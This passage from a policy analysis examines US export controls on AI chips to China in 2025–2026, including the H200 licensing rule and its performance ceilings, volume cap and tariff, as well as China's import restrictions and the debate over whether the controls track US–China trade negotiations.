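The packaging rule would be simple, since BIS could reuse its existing HBM threshold. It would also be severe, because all HBM exceeded that threshold when BIS set it. The rule would catch practically every data-centre chip that uses HBM, however slow its processor, though a designer might avoid the rule by using a different kind of memory. A bandwidth limit would apply to chips with any kind of memory, and BIS could adjust the number as chips change, which the institute saw as the limit's main advantage. But designers could design around a bandwidth limit, as they did with the TPP limit.

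BIS has only partly adopted the bandwidth idea. It put a bandwidth test in the January 2026 ceiling but not in the licence threshold for finished AI chips, so the control on the H20 still depends on the government's letter to Nvidia.

### A ceiling tied to Chinese chips

The critics disagree about what the limit should follow. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), proposed a moving limit in a letter to the commerce secretary. Under his proposal, American companies could sell China chips slightly better than the best it makes in commercial quantities. To prevent what he called "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips", the government would also keep China's total computing power, domestic and imported, at or below 10 percent of the American total.

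For a single chip, this could be looser than the 2025 rules. The 910C has a TPP of about 12,700, more than twice the licence threshold, and Moolenaar named it China's leading chip in quality and quantity. The H200 is roughly a quarter faster, so it would probably still exceed the limit.

The cap on the total would be the main constraint. A 21-fold to 49-fold American lead puts China at 2 to 5 percent of the US level in newly made computing power, which leaves room for some sales. The Institute for Progress estimates that unlimited H200 sales would cut the lead to between 6.7-fold and 1.2-fold, which would put China at 15 to 83 percent, far over the cap. To apply the cap, however, BIS would have to know how much computing power China produces, and the highest estimate in the table is seven times the lowest. BIS could apply a frozen limit without knowing this, which is a practical argument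 for McGuire's side.

Moolenaar also wanted the same limit to apply to chips that Chinese companies rent from American cloud providers. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026), he called BIS's November 2026 rule restricting remote access an important step.

### Civilian buyers and military users

Exporters applying under the January rule must certify that Chinese military and intelligence users will not get access to the chips. The critics think nobody can honestly promise this. China's policy of military-civil fusion encourages companies to share technology with the armed forces, and CNAS adds that Chinese law requires them to help. CNAS cites research from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which found that nearly three-quarters of the organisations that won multiple AI contracts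 from the Chinese military were civilian firms reporting no state ownership.

IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* points to dozens of military tenders for tools built on DeepSeek's models. Other procurement records describe plans to use AI for command, surveillance, battlefield decisions and deepfakes. Exporters cannot check from abroad who logs in to a Chinese data centre. Nvidia could add location verification to its chips, which would help to catch chips moved to a military site. But an officer can rent the same chips over a network without moving them.

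The list of approved buyers supports the critics. Tencent received approval for 150,000 chips and Alibaba for 75,000. Inquisitr reports that both are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, though the department added some of the approved buyers only after BIS had cleared their licences. In a January 2026 letter, the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP asked for strict enforcement of the ban on military use, even if that stopped all H200 exports.

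It is harder to deny China's military what it needs, because running an existing model takes little hardware. A server with eight H20s has 768 GB of memory, enough for the 671 billion parameters of DeepSeek's V3 at one byte each. China already had about a million H20s in early 2025, so no limit on future sales can stop its military from running a model like that for a modest number of users.

The critics' better answer is that the number of chips and the quality of models matter to the military. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* favours selling chips that match Chinese ones, but warns that large numbers of less advanced chips could power military systems and intelligence analysis. China's army can also adopt any model that civilian companies train. Limiting sales therefore affects the military mostly by slowing those companies down, and how well that works depends on how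 much computing power improves their models.

### How far computing power decides model quality

The usual counterexample is DeepSeek, which trained V3 on H800s. MeriTalk reported that Moolenaar's committee obtained documents indicating that DeepSeek got so much out of these chips by designing its algorithms, software and hardware use together, with extensive help from Nvidia. Many commentators took this as proof that good models do not require huge numbers of advanced chips.

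Gregory Allen of CSIS rejected that conclusion in testimony to Congress. DeepSeek's published cost of about $5.6 million covered the 2.8 million chip-hours of the final training run, but not the hundreds of earlier experiments that taught the company how to carry it out. A company with more chips can run more such experiments, and it benefits from efficiency gains too.

McGuire's own figures allow a rough test of how much the lead in chips is worth. The computing power used to train the most advanced models has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. If computing power alone decided quality, and training runs differed as much as the two countries' chip supplies, the lag in years would be:

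Lag = ln(American lead) ÷ ln(4.2)

A 21-fold American lead in computing power would put Chinese models 2.1 years behind, and a 49-fold lead would put them 2.7 years behind. They actually trail the best American models by months. The comparison is crude, since a Chinese company can put a large share of its chips into one training run, and today's models come from chips bought earlier. But the difference between the estimated and actual lag is large enough to suggest that computing power inside China explains only part of model quality.

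The Republican chairmen of the House Intelligence and Foreign Affairs committees, who support the controls, said in April 2026 after a classified briefing that the controls had strengthened the American advantage but that China was getting around them. They cited smuggling, remote access and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). Their statement (House Intelligence Committee, 2026) gives no public evidence of how much each route contributes. If they are right, a fixed performance limit will achieve much less than its advocates hope unless the government also closes those routes.

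The advantage may show more clearly in how much AI a country can use than in how good its best model is. OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for research, according to the Carnegie Endowment. A company that can serve more customers earns more money to spend on its next model. IAPS estimates that 100,000 H200s could in theory let DeepSeek serve over 800 million users a month. A Chinese company without those chips may publish an excellent model and still struggle to run it for everyone who wants it.

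Jason Hsu of the Hudson Institute argued in 2026 that denying individual chips matters less strategically than it once did, because competition now depends on data centres, power supply and speed of deployment. McGuire's answer, based on his list of inputs, is that China has the electricity and can put up the buildings, so if it lacks chips, that shortage is what limits its data centres.

Others object that the controls push China to make its own chips sooner. CSIS writes that the controls have led Beijing to speed up an unprecedented drive for self-sufficiency. The Institute for Progress replies that Beijing would pursue self-sufficiency anyway, and that selling H200s would give China foreign chips on top of its domestic ones. The institute's forecast of low Chinese output depends on the United States and its allies keeping and strengthening their controls on chipmaking equipment. If those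 controls weakened, freezing the limit on finished chips would protect much less of the U.S. lead.

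## The view that older American chips should be sold to China

People who want to sell older American chips to China worry more than the critics do about Chinese self-sufficiency. They think the United States is better off if China runs its AI on slightly outdated American chips than if it learns to do without them. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, is the best-known advocate. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes BIS, has also defended the idea. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, was already arguing for it in 2025, when the dispute was still about the H20.

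### The case for selling

The argument about dependence starts with software. AI developers use libraries of ready-made routines and rarely program a chip directly. For Nvidia's chips, these libraries run on CUDA, a software platform the company has built up since 2006. Huawei's chips need different software, so a Chinese company that switches has to replace or retune the lowest layers of its code and track down new faults. As long as most Chinese developers stay with CUDA, Huawei has fewer users to report problems and write tools, so switching remains unattractive to other companies.

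Lutnick said on CNBC in July 2025, when the government was about to let Nvidia sell the H20 again, that the aim was to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. He called the H20 Nvidia's fourth-best chip. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), put the aim more mildly when the bureau announced the H200 policy in January 2026. He said controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". President Trump's reasons were mainly economic. *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, a client note from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, quotes him on jobs, manufacturing and the benefit to taxpayers.

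The second argument is that sales to China help pay for research. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* holds that the American market alone is too small to pay for each new generation of chips, so a company shut out of China has less to spend on the next one. Huang told investors in May 2025 that China's AI market was worth $50 billion and was "effectively closed to US industry", according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

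Huang's third argument is that restricting American suppliers could leave Huawei with a protected home market in which to expand its production and spread its standards. In remarks prepared for two House committees on 1 December 2026, he compared this with 5G mobile networks, where Huawei became a leading supplier worldwide and the United States had no large manufacturer of its own.

ITIF accepts that the government should keep advanced AI technology from the Chinese military, and it supports the controls on chipmaking machines that the United States coordinated with Japan and the Netherlands. "It’s much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish," it writes. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, would withhold both the machines and powerful chips, so he and ITIF disagree only about the chips. Amodei and Huang both have a commercial interest in the policy, since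 Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers and Nvidia would like to supply them.

### Replacing Huawei's chips or adding to them

These benefits depend partly on whether an Nvidia chip sold in China replaces a Huawei chip or adds to the supply. If it replaces one of equal power, Huawei loses revenue and China gains no computing power. If Huawei sells just as many chips as before, the sale adds to China's computing power without hurting Huawei.

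If China imported large numbers of H200s, many of them would add to its total supply even if Huawei sold no chips at all. McGuire's estimates imply that China makes about 400,000 H200-equivalents a year. A million imported H200s could replace at most those 400,000, so China would have at least 600,000 more than without the imports, a gain of 150 percent. If China made 1.6 million, the upper bound of McGuire's high case, all the imports could replace Chinese chips. Huang's argument therefore becomes stronger as Chinese production grows, and it was weakest in early 2026, when most estimates of that production were low.

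The software argument is stronger during a shortage. A developer who gets H200s stays with CUDA even if Huawei sells its entire output to someone else. But the United States can use this dependence only by threatening to stop future sales, and that threat is weak once a company has enough chips for the next few years and time to switch to Huawei's chips.

The argument about research money was stronger two years ago than it is now. In the fiscal year to January 2025, Nvidia sold about $17 billion of products to China, including Hong Kong, and spent about $13 billion on research, according to its accounts. Its sales elsewhere have since grown very fast. In the quarter to July 2026, H200 shipments to Chinese customers made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, EconoTimes reports, so the company hardly needed them to pay for research.

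ITIF's paper is also weak support for selling the H200. It treats the H20 as comparable to the H100, the first leading chip of Nvidia's Hopper generation. Their memory is roughly comparable, but the H20 has only 15 percent of the H100's TPP. The H200 matches the H100's processing speed and has faster memory. Someone persuaded by ITIF to sell the H20 could consistently oppose selling the H200.

### What the January 2026 rule requires

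The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put much of this view into practice in its January 2026 rule, which moved the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review for buyers in China and Macau. To qualify, a chip must have both a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. McGuire writes that meeting either limit is enough, but BIS's text uses "and" each time.

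The difference would matter for a chip with a very fast processor and cheaper, slower memory. A chip with a TPP of 60,000 and a bandwidth of 2,000 GB per second would qualify if passing one test were enough, but under the actual text it still faces a presumption of denial. The 2022 control had the looser structure, which let Nvidia sell the A800.

The H200 reaches about three-quarters of both the TPP limit and the bandwidth limit. AMD's MI325X reaches 99.6 percent of the TPP limit and 92 percent of the bandwidth limit, so BIS probably chose the limits to fit the AMD chip.

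The rule also makes it hard for Nvidia to design another chip for China just under the limit, as it did with the A800, H800 and H20. Under the 50 percent volume cap, a chip that nobody has bought in the United States has a quota of zero. An applicant must also explain any change to a model's specifications since its launch. According to the rule's summary, the chip must have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. The list of certifications doesn't include that condition, but the volume cap has a similar effect.

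Kessler's statement that controls should "evolve with changes in technology" suggests that the ceiling would rise as chips age, but BIS wrote no such mechanism into the rule. BIS would have to raise the TPP limit by more than 70 percent and the bandwidth limit by about a quarter to admit the B200, and it has not done so in the eleven months since.

### Thirteen times more powerful than what?

McGuire describes the newly eligible chips as 13 times more powerful than those the United States previously permitted. He doesn't give the baseline, and the result changes a great deal with the choice:

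Increase = new ceiling ÷ old limit

| Old limit (TPP) | What the figure represents | New ceiling of 21,000 | The H200 itself (15,832) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | Lowest TPP at which the control can cover a data-centre chip | 13.1 times | 9.9 times |
| 2,370 | Nvidia's H20 | 8.9 times | 6.7 times |
| 4,800 | TPP at which the control covers every chip | 4.4 times | 3.3 times |

His figure therefore matches a baseline of 1,600. Under the general thresholds, an exporter could sell China any data-centre chip with a TPP below 1,600 without a licence, whatever its performance density. Exporters could also sell some chips above 1,600 if their performance density was low enough, including the H20.

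At the other extreme, a chip just under 4,800 stayed outside the control only if its performance density was below 1.6. That required a die area of about 3,000 square millimetres, nearly four times the H20's. A manufacturer would have had to join several very large dies, which was legal but not very practical.

The H20 is the fairest baseline for what Chinese companies could buy, although it too needed a licence from April 2025. The new performance limit is about nine times the H20's performance, and the best Nvidia chip available under that limit is almost seven times as fast as the H20. The new limit on memory bandwidth is only 1.6 times the H20's bandwidth, so the change helps Chinese companies much more with training models than with running them for a single user.

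### How many chips the cap allows

The preamble to the rule describes the 50 percent cap in shipments, but the regulation measures it in total TPP. The two measures are equivalent for a single model with fixed specifications. American sales are counted from the product's launch, so a company can use sales from earlier years to justify exports now, and each additional chip sold in the United States raises the cap by half a chip.

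IAPS puts the cap in January 2026 at 900,000 H200-equivalents, which implies American sales of 1.8 million. McGuire puts American sales at about 2 million H200s and the cap at 1 million. He adds that American customers probably bought another 2 million H100s, which would allow a further million exports because the H100 is also under both limits. IAPS doubts that BIS would approve those H100 exports, because the administration's tariff announcement named only the H200 and the MI325X.

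| Estimate | US sales | Cap on exports to China |
|---|---|---|
| IAPS, January 2026 | 1.8 million | 900,000 |
| McGuire, H200 only | 2 million | 1 million |
| IAPS, a year later if sales kept their initial pace | 3 million | 1.5 million |
| McGuire, H200 and H100 | 4 million | 2 million |

The third row is a high estimate because IAPS expected the cap to level off. Even so, the cap was large compared with Chinese production. IAPS equated 900,000 chips with about two years of Chinese production, and the Institute for Progress estimates it cites range from 1.5 to 4 years.

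The cap was small compared with demand. McGuire cites reports that Chinese companies had already ordered about 2 million H200s. By May 2026, BIS had licensed 879,868 chips, about 98 percent of IAPS's January estimate of the cap. BIS hasn't explained how it arrived at its total, but the approvals are consistent with officials applying the cap.

### Testing and the 25 percent tariff

The new policy covers only exports from the United States, although TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan. If Nvidia applied to ship H200s straight from Taiwan to Shanghai, it would still face a presumption of denial. Nvidia has to bring the chips to the United States first, where an independent laboratory checks their speed, memory and connections. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in the sale. It can test a representative sample from each batch instead of every chip.

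Sending the chips through the United States also lets the government collect a fee. According to a legal summary on JD Supra, President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow the sales in exchange for a 25 percent fee. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but chips that stop in the United States for testing are also imports, which the government can subject to a tariff. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the tariff has the same performance thresholds as the licensing rule.

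IAPS thinks the arrangement might not survive a court challenge, but Nvidia and AMD benefit from it and are unlikely to sue. It estimates the most the tariff could raise at about $6.75 billion, which implies a price of $30,000 per chip:

0.25 × 900,000 × $30,000 = $6.75 billion

That equals 0.13 percent of US federal tax revenue in 2025. The tariff may have made the policy easier to defend politically, but the revenue is too small to be a serious reason for or against it.

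### Which promises BIS can check

Besides passing the laboratory test, an exporter has to certify that the sale will not delay any American order for advanced chips or take factory capacity away from chips for American users. It must also certify that military and intelligence users will not get the chips or remote access to them. The exporter has to describe the buyer's physical security and customer checks, and list intended remote users from China and seven other countries. If the buyer rents out computing power, it may not pass on model weights (a model's learned parameters) to undisclosed users without permission from BIS.

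BIS could check some of these far more easily than others:

| Condition | Evidence available to BIS | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Chip is under the performance limits | Laboratory results | The laboratory may test only a sample |
| Exports stay under the 50 percent cap | The exporter's sales records | BIS needs to audit them |
| No delay for American customers | Complaints from those customers | They must link the delay to a Chinese order |
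| No diversion of factory capacity | TSMC's order books | BIS has no routine access to them |
| No military use or remote access | The buyer's own customer list | BIS cannot see who logs in |
| No unauthorised transfer of model weights | Almost none | Copying a file inside China leaves no trace for BIS |

IAPS says that American customers at least have a reason to complain about delays, while chip factories have no reason to report how they divide their capacity. It expects checking to be even harder if BIS is under political pressure to approve sales. McGuire adds that Commerce has few ways to prove that a certification is knowingly false. He considers the supply certification almost impossible to make honestly, because high-bandwidth memory is scarce and every stack used in a chip for China is unavailable for another chip. He thinks the rule would block most or all exports if officials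 applied it faithfully, but would protect very little if they applied it loosely.

The supply problem is smaller for chips that already exist, because selling H200s from stock uses no factory capacity. The exporter could truthfully sign the certification if no American customer wanted those chips.

BIS says in the rule that it "will routinely confirm" the relevant parts of the certifications by any method it thinks appropriate. Officials can also refuse an application they don't believe. A company that knowingly lies to BIS commits a crime, and ArentFox Schiff warns exporters of "certification risk" in the title of its note. Licensed sales also give officials the names of buyers and intended users, which smuggling does not.

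This reply is convincing for Nvidia and AMD, which have offices, records and executives in the United States, but much less so for the Chinese buyers, who control access to the chips after delivery. If a buyer makes a false promise and the exporter passes it on in good faith, only the buyer has lied, and American courts cannot easily reach the buyer.

At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked whether Nvidia's licence applications had accurately described the risk of military access. Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Huang defended Nvidia's position that the Chinese military was unlikely to depend on American technology. An army has good reason to avoid equipment that a rival could stop supplying, but so do Chinese companies that the government considers strategically important. Sales can make China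 dependent only if those companies keep buying.

### What China bought

China's government held down sales more than the American rule did. On the day BIS released the rule, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) cited a statement by David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, that China was "rejecting" the H200. Washington later approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Beijing then decided case by case how many chips these buyers could import.

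James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came only in August. Each company had American approval for, as James understood it, up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China. The January rule still shut out Chinese companies' data centres in other countries, so Hong Kong and Macau were the only places off the mainland where the buyers had a realistic chance of keeping the chips with American approval.

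In early November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to cross the border, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000.

Nvidia's accounts suggest a smaller trade. Nvidia took a charge of $0.4 billion in the first half of its fiscal year, which it attributed to Chinese restrictions that had kept it from selling all the H200s it had licences for. It sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

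That is about 80,000 chips at IAPS's implied price of $30,000 each, or 9 percent of the 900,000 cap. They would add about 20 percent to a yearly Chinese output of 400,000 H200-equivalents, compared with the 250 percent that McGuire calculated for a million chips.

The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with these sales. At the same price, 600,000 chips would be worth $18 billion, more than seven times what Nvidia reported for the quarter, and its sales in the previous quarter were small. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of those chips as sold, or the two people overestimated the stock. Estimates of China's computing power should exclude the stored chips until Beijing lets them in, but they could arrive quickly if it changed its policy.

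This experience weakens the dependence argument but does not refute it. Chinese companies wanted the chips and would probably have kept using CUDA if they could have bought more. Their government stopped them because it did not want them to rely on American suppliers. ITIF warned in 2025 that sudden changes in American policy push foreign customers towards Chinese suppliers, and the H20's restriction and release that year may have had that effect. But the state chip funds that ITIF lists began in 2014, long before the AI chip controls, so a steadier American policy might not have changed the Chinese government's decision.

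### Nvidia's halt and Huang's testimony

On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. She did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent.

BIS had issued its rule on remote access the day before Kress spoke. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Nvidia also created a board committee on national security and export controls on the day of her announcement. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, as saying that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace". Nvidia may have stopped the sales because of politics in Washington, because Beijing was not letting the chips in, or both.

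The halt doesn't count as a tighter American limit, because the sales ceiling is still 21,000 TPP and BIS still reviews applications case by case. Nvidia could start shipping again without any change in the regulations, and AMD can apply on the same terms.

Huang was back as chief executive when he appeared before Congress in December. Some of what he told lawmakers sounded like support for a stricter approach, including his statement that national security "must set the boundaries". But his written statement of 1 December also argued against tighter export controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*).

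He conceded more on enforcement. Two days later he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, and that he had only recently seen Nvidia's place in geopolitics clearly. He promised to share information about possible diversion and described Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's software for locating its chips. Nvidia plans to use it on more than 100,000 data-centre processors, according to EconoTimes. The software could help officials find chips that have gone to the wrong country, and Nvidia could use it while continuing to sell H200s to approved buyers in China.

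The committee also wants to question Lutnick about the government's part in the sales. It expects him on 17 December and has authorised a subpoena in case he doesn't appear, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*.

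## The view that chip limits follow the trade talks with China

One explanation of the chip limits is that Washington uses them to bargain with Beijing. Officials impose controls to get something, such as rare earths, and lift them once they have it. If that is right, controls should tighten when talks go badly and ease when they go well, rather than move steadily in one direction. The date to watch is 10 January 2027, when the current trade truce expires.

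Members of the administration have offered this explanation. In July 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side in the trade talks, told Bloomberg Television that the restriction on Nvidia's H20 had been a "negotiating chip".

Alicia Garcia Herrero, chief Asia-Pacific economist at the French bank Natixis, says in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) that Chinese officials blame the latest restrictions on divisions inside the US administration, which gives them good reason to protect their relationship with President Trump himself. She thinks they need to "negotiate night and day" with the friendlier members of his team, which makes sense only if talks can change the controls. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group expects less from talks on chips. He says in Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade,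 tech disputes linger* (2026) that the two governments may start with farm trade because it is much easier to settle.

Zhu Feng, dean of international studies at Nanjing University, disagrees that chip limits follow the trade talks. He told China Money Network that summits will not change America's basic choice to compete with China.

### The H20 in 2025

The restriction on the H20 came during a tariff fight between the United States and China. Trump announced worldwide tariffs on 2 April 2025, China responded two days later with controls on seven rare earth elements, and by 11 April each country had tariffs of well over 100 percent on the other's goods. On 9 April the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, citing the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for inventory and orders it could no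 longer use.

The timing is weaker evidence for this view than it looks. According to press reports, officials had been discussing limits on the H20 since January, when DeepSeek's success drew attention to the chips China could still buy. They may well have restricted the chip for security reasons and found only later that the restriction was useful in the talks.

Negotiators agreed a truce in Geneva in May, and in London in June China agreed to allow more rare earth exports. Administration officials said at the time that the H20 was not up for negotiation. In mid-July the government told Nvidia that it would grant licences for the chip. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets," referring to the rare earth magnets that American manufacturers were short of. His and Bessent's statements are the most direct evidence for the bargaining view. However,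 both men were explaining a reversal that many in Congress disliked, and it was easier to defend as part of a deal.

In August Trump added the condition that Nvidia and AMD pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from selling the H20 and AMD's comparable chip in China. He said he had first asked Nvidia for 20 percent. Trump negotiated this with the two American companies, and China gave nothing in return. Nvidia said later that month that the government had not published a regulation to put the arrangement into effect. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, partly because Chinese officials had discouraged companies from buying them.

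### Rare earths and the rule on half-owned companies

China refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths and makes a similar share of the strongest magnets, which go into electric motors, hard drives and missiles. Its export licence system works much like the American one, so officials can slow shipments without announcing a ban. In May 2025 Ford stopped work at a Chicago car plant for a week because it had run out of magnets.

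Beijing had already linked minerals to chips in December 2024, when it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) says the ban was widely seen as retaliation for the Biden administration's expanded restrictions on chip technology, which included the control on high-bandwidth memory.

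The largest exchange began at the end of September 2025, when BIS issued the Affiliates Rule. Until then, Entity List restrictions did not automatically cover a listed company's legally separate subsidiaries, so the company could often keep buying through a subsidiary with a different name. Under the new rule, the restrictions on listed companies also apply to any company that they own by half or more:

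Combined stake of listed owners ≥ 50%

If one listed company owns 30 percent of a distributor and another owns 25 percent, their combined stake is 55 percent and the rule covers the distributor. It also covers companies further down a chain of ownership.

The rule would mainly affect the ordinary chips, machine parts and software that affiliates can currently buy freely. It matters less for advanced AI chips, because exporters already need a licence to sell those to any Chinese-owned company.

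Ten days after BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, China announced much wider rare earth controls. Foreign companies would have needed Chinese permission to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. This closely resembles the American foreign direct product rule, which Washington uses to control chips made in Taiwan. China also said it would review each application to use the materials in making advanced chips individually, which could have affected the factories that supply Nvidia.

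Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. The United States then suspended its new rule for a year to get China to suspend its response for the same period. This returned the two countries' export controls roughly to where they had been in early September.

Both suspensions are still in place. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the American one from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) treats this as part of the truce, and the Chinese dates support that reading. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that on 9 November China extended its pause on the rare earth controls to 10 January too. Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures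 on 11 US entities for two months* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry also extended its suspension of sanctions on 11 American organisations that day, in line with trade talks held in September.

BIS only suspended the Affiliates Rule, so the rule returns if BIS does nothing before the suspension ends. For this one control, a breakdown in talks, or even a missed deadline, would mean tighter rules.

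### What the presidents settled in 2026

Trump and Xi have met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November, and they expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Ng reports that the first two meetings produced joint bodies on trade and investment, a framework for cutting tariffs on $30 billion of goods, a promise to communicate better about AI risks, and an extension of the truce to January. None of these results changes what China can buy.

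The Shenzhen summit produced no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). The Chinese account mentions more cooperation on AI and an action plan for stable relations. Trump seemed to distinguish between the most advanced chips, which he would keep from China, and less advanced ones, which American companies could go on selling.

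If Trump were using the sales ceiling to bargain with China, these meetings would have been obvious times to do so. He could have offered Blackwell chips in return for a longer truce, or threatened to withdraw the H200, but the ceiling stayed at 21,000 TPP all year.

The performance ceiling may give the United States little leverage in the trade talks. BIS raised it in January during a truce, and no Chinese concession in return has become public. Beijing then kept most of the licensed H200s out of the mainland. The United States will not get many rare earths by offering chips that Beijing does not want Chinese companies to import, and threatening to withhold those chips is hardly more useful.

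### The dispute between Lutnick and other officials

Whether the United States uses its controls in bargaining also depends on who decides, and the president's advisers disagreed in 2026. Their immediate disagreement was over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that officials suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed has denied any wrongdoing.

Citing six high-level sources, Caputo and Curi (2026) report in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Axios, 11 November) that Trump approved action against suspected diversion in May, in August and on 5 November, and that Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, resisted it. On 5 November Bessent pressed Lutnick in the White House Situation Room, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer sided with Bessent.

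The group went to the Oval Office that afternoon. Lutnick warned that the controls "will start a trade war with China", and the others replied that China was already doing what he feared. Trump called Elon Musk, who supported the controls, and then told the group to go ahead. Outside the room, according to the same sources, Lutnick offered to develop some options and come back. Six days later, Commerce had still not acted.

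Commerce Department spokesperson Kristen Eichamer denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick and would not immediately comment on the other allegations. Two people also described a confrontation to CNN, according to *US Treasury Secy Confronts Commerce Secy Over Reluctance to Flag Nvidia Chip* (2026), though they could be among those who spoke to Axios.

Bessent publicly confirmed the underlying disagreement on 13 November, when he said that the Treasury, State and Defense departments had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). EconoTimes' *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Dec. 10 on Nvidia Chip Export Case* (2026) reports that he also named the trade representative. This is good evidence of a long delay at Commerce, but the details of the Oval Office meeting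 come from anonymous officials, most of whom probably wanted Lutnick to lose the argument.

Bessent and Greer, the two officials most responsible for trade negotiations, wanted the tougher controls, while the secretary in charge of export controls feared they would harm the trade relationship. This is not what the bargaining view would suggest. Bessent and Greer presumably had a good idea of what Beijing would tolerate and judged that the truce could survive the controls.

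BIS issued a rule on 16 November that restricts data centres abroad from serving Chinese companies and requires licences for chips going to five more countries. BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's staff for security policy. An agency does not usually credit others with writing its regulations. Commerce may have wanted to distance itself from the rule, or the White House may have wanted to show that Lutnick no longer controlled the matter.

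Trump sounded undecided that day. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aides Bessent, Lutnick clash over chip exports* reports that he said he understood "both sides", that action could cause a "blow-up with China", and that he would make a decision. He had already approved action three times, if the Axios account is right. Trump's approval is therefore weak evidence that a control will follow soon, and a forecaster should wait for the published rule.

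### Testing the view against the calendar

The bargaining view can be made to fit almost any change in the controls. Its supporters can describe a new control before a summit as leverage, one after a summit as a sign that the summit failed, and a relaxation at any time as a concession. Testing the view requires deciding in advance what would count against it. In the table, a change fits the view if Washington tightened controls while relations were getting worse, or loosened or paused a control as part of an improvement in relations.

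| Date | American action | State of the trade talks | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | Tariffs rising by the week | Yes, though discussions began earlier |
| 13 May 2025 | Warning to companies about using Huawei's AI chips | Day after the Geneva truce | No |
| July 2025 | Release of the H20 | A month after the London deal | Yes |
| September 2025 | Affiliates Rule | Truce in force | No |
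| November 2025 | Suspension of the Affiliates Rule | Days after Busan | Yes |
| January 2026 | Higher sales ceiling | Truce in force | Partly, as China gave nothing known in return |
| 9 November 2026 | Longer suspension of the Affiliates Rule | Extension of the truce to the same date | Yes |
| 16 November 2026 | Rule on data centres abroad | Three days before Shenzhen | No |
| 23 November 2026 | Entity List entry for Megaspeed | Four days after Shenzhen | No |

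Three of the four relaxations and pauses fit this view, and the fourth fits partly. Of the five tighter measures, only the H20 restriction fits. Nine events are too few to establish a firm rule, and someone else might classify two or three of them differently. Even so, the trade talks seem to be a much better guide to when Washington will relax or pause controls than to when it will tighten them.

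The November 2026 rule is the hardest for this view to explain. Morrison Foerster gives its effective date as 19 November, the day Trump met Xi and ten days after both governments had extended their suspensions. Politics in Washington had changed. US intelligence suspected a Megaspeed employee of being a Chinese agent, and news of her relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had made the delay at Commerce very hard to defend. The Democrats had also just won both houses of Congress.

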